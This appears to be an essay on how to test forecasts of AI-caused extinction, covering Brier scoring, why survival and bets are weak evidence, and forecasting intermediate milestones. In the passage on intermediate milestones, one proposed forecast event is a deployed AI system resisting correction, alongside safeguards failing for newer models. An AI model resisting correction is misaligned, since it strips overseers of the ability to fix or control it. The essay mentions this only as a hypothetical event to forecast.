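Mueller is right that survival will not refute a 10% forecast, but it will not make the forecast "90 percent right" either. The standard way to grade a probability forecast is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. If humanity survives, a 50% forecast scores 0.25, a 10% forecast scores 0.01, and a 1% forecast scores 0.0001, so the 1% forecast does only slightly better than the 10% one.

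One day's weather is weak evidence of whether a forecaster's probabilities are right, but forecasters make predictions every day, so we can check them against many outcomes. Nobody can do this with extinction. Each decade of survival favours a forecast of a 1% chance of extinction per decade over a forecast of 10% by a factor of only 1.1, so it would take 32 decades of survival to favour the lower forecast by 20 to 1.

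Bets are a poor test of how strongly people believe in predictions of doom. A person who expects to be dead has no use for winnings, so the sceptic has to pay first and collect later if the world survives. If a sceptic hands over $100 today, someone who believes in a 10% chance of doom within ten years should be willing to repay up to about $111 at the end of that period, ignoring ordinary interest. That adds roughly one percentage point of interest a year, which is too little to reveal much about what either person believes.

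In September 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate and proposed a bet that the audience's vote would decide. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined and suggested that bets should be "over verifiable predictions, not audience persuasion". He was right, because an audience can vote for the better speaker.

Forecasters could instead predict the steps that are supposed to lead to disaster. They might give the probability that, by a given date, AI will carry out a company's research without human help, a deployed system will resist correction, or safeguards that worked for one generation of models will fail for the next. Suppose one forecaster gives ten such events a 70% chance each, another gives them 20%, and seven of them happen. If the events are independent, the results favour the first forecaster by about 340 to 1, which is far stronger evidence for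 choosing between the two than centuries of survival would provide.

Such tests have a limit, because a forecaster could be right about every step except the one that kills people. They work best when both sides agree in advance which events would change their minds about that final step, and exactly what counts. Buck Shlegeris's estimate, which Wennerberg quotes, helpfully has a deadline only a year away, but people could argue at length about whether a war or an epidemic counted as "collateral damage" from AI.

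Forecasters should also give separate figures for a world in which governments pause AI development and one in which they do not. Otherwise, if a pause came and nothing terrible happened, the alarmists would say the pause had saved everyone and the sceptics would say there had been nothing to fear, as happened with the year 2000 fault. Separate figures would show how much difference each side had expected a pause to make before anyone knew the outcome, though they would not settle the dispute.
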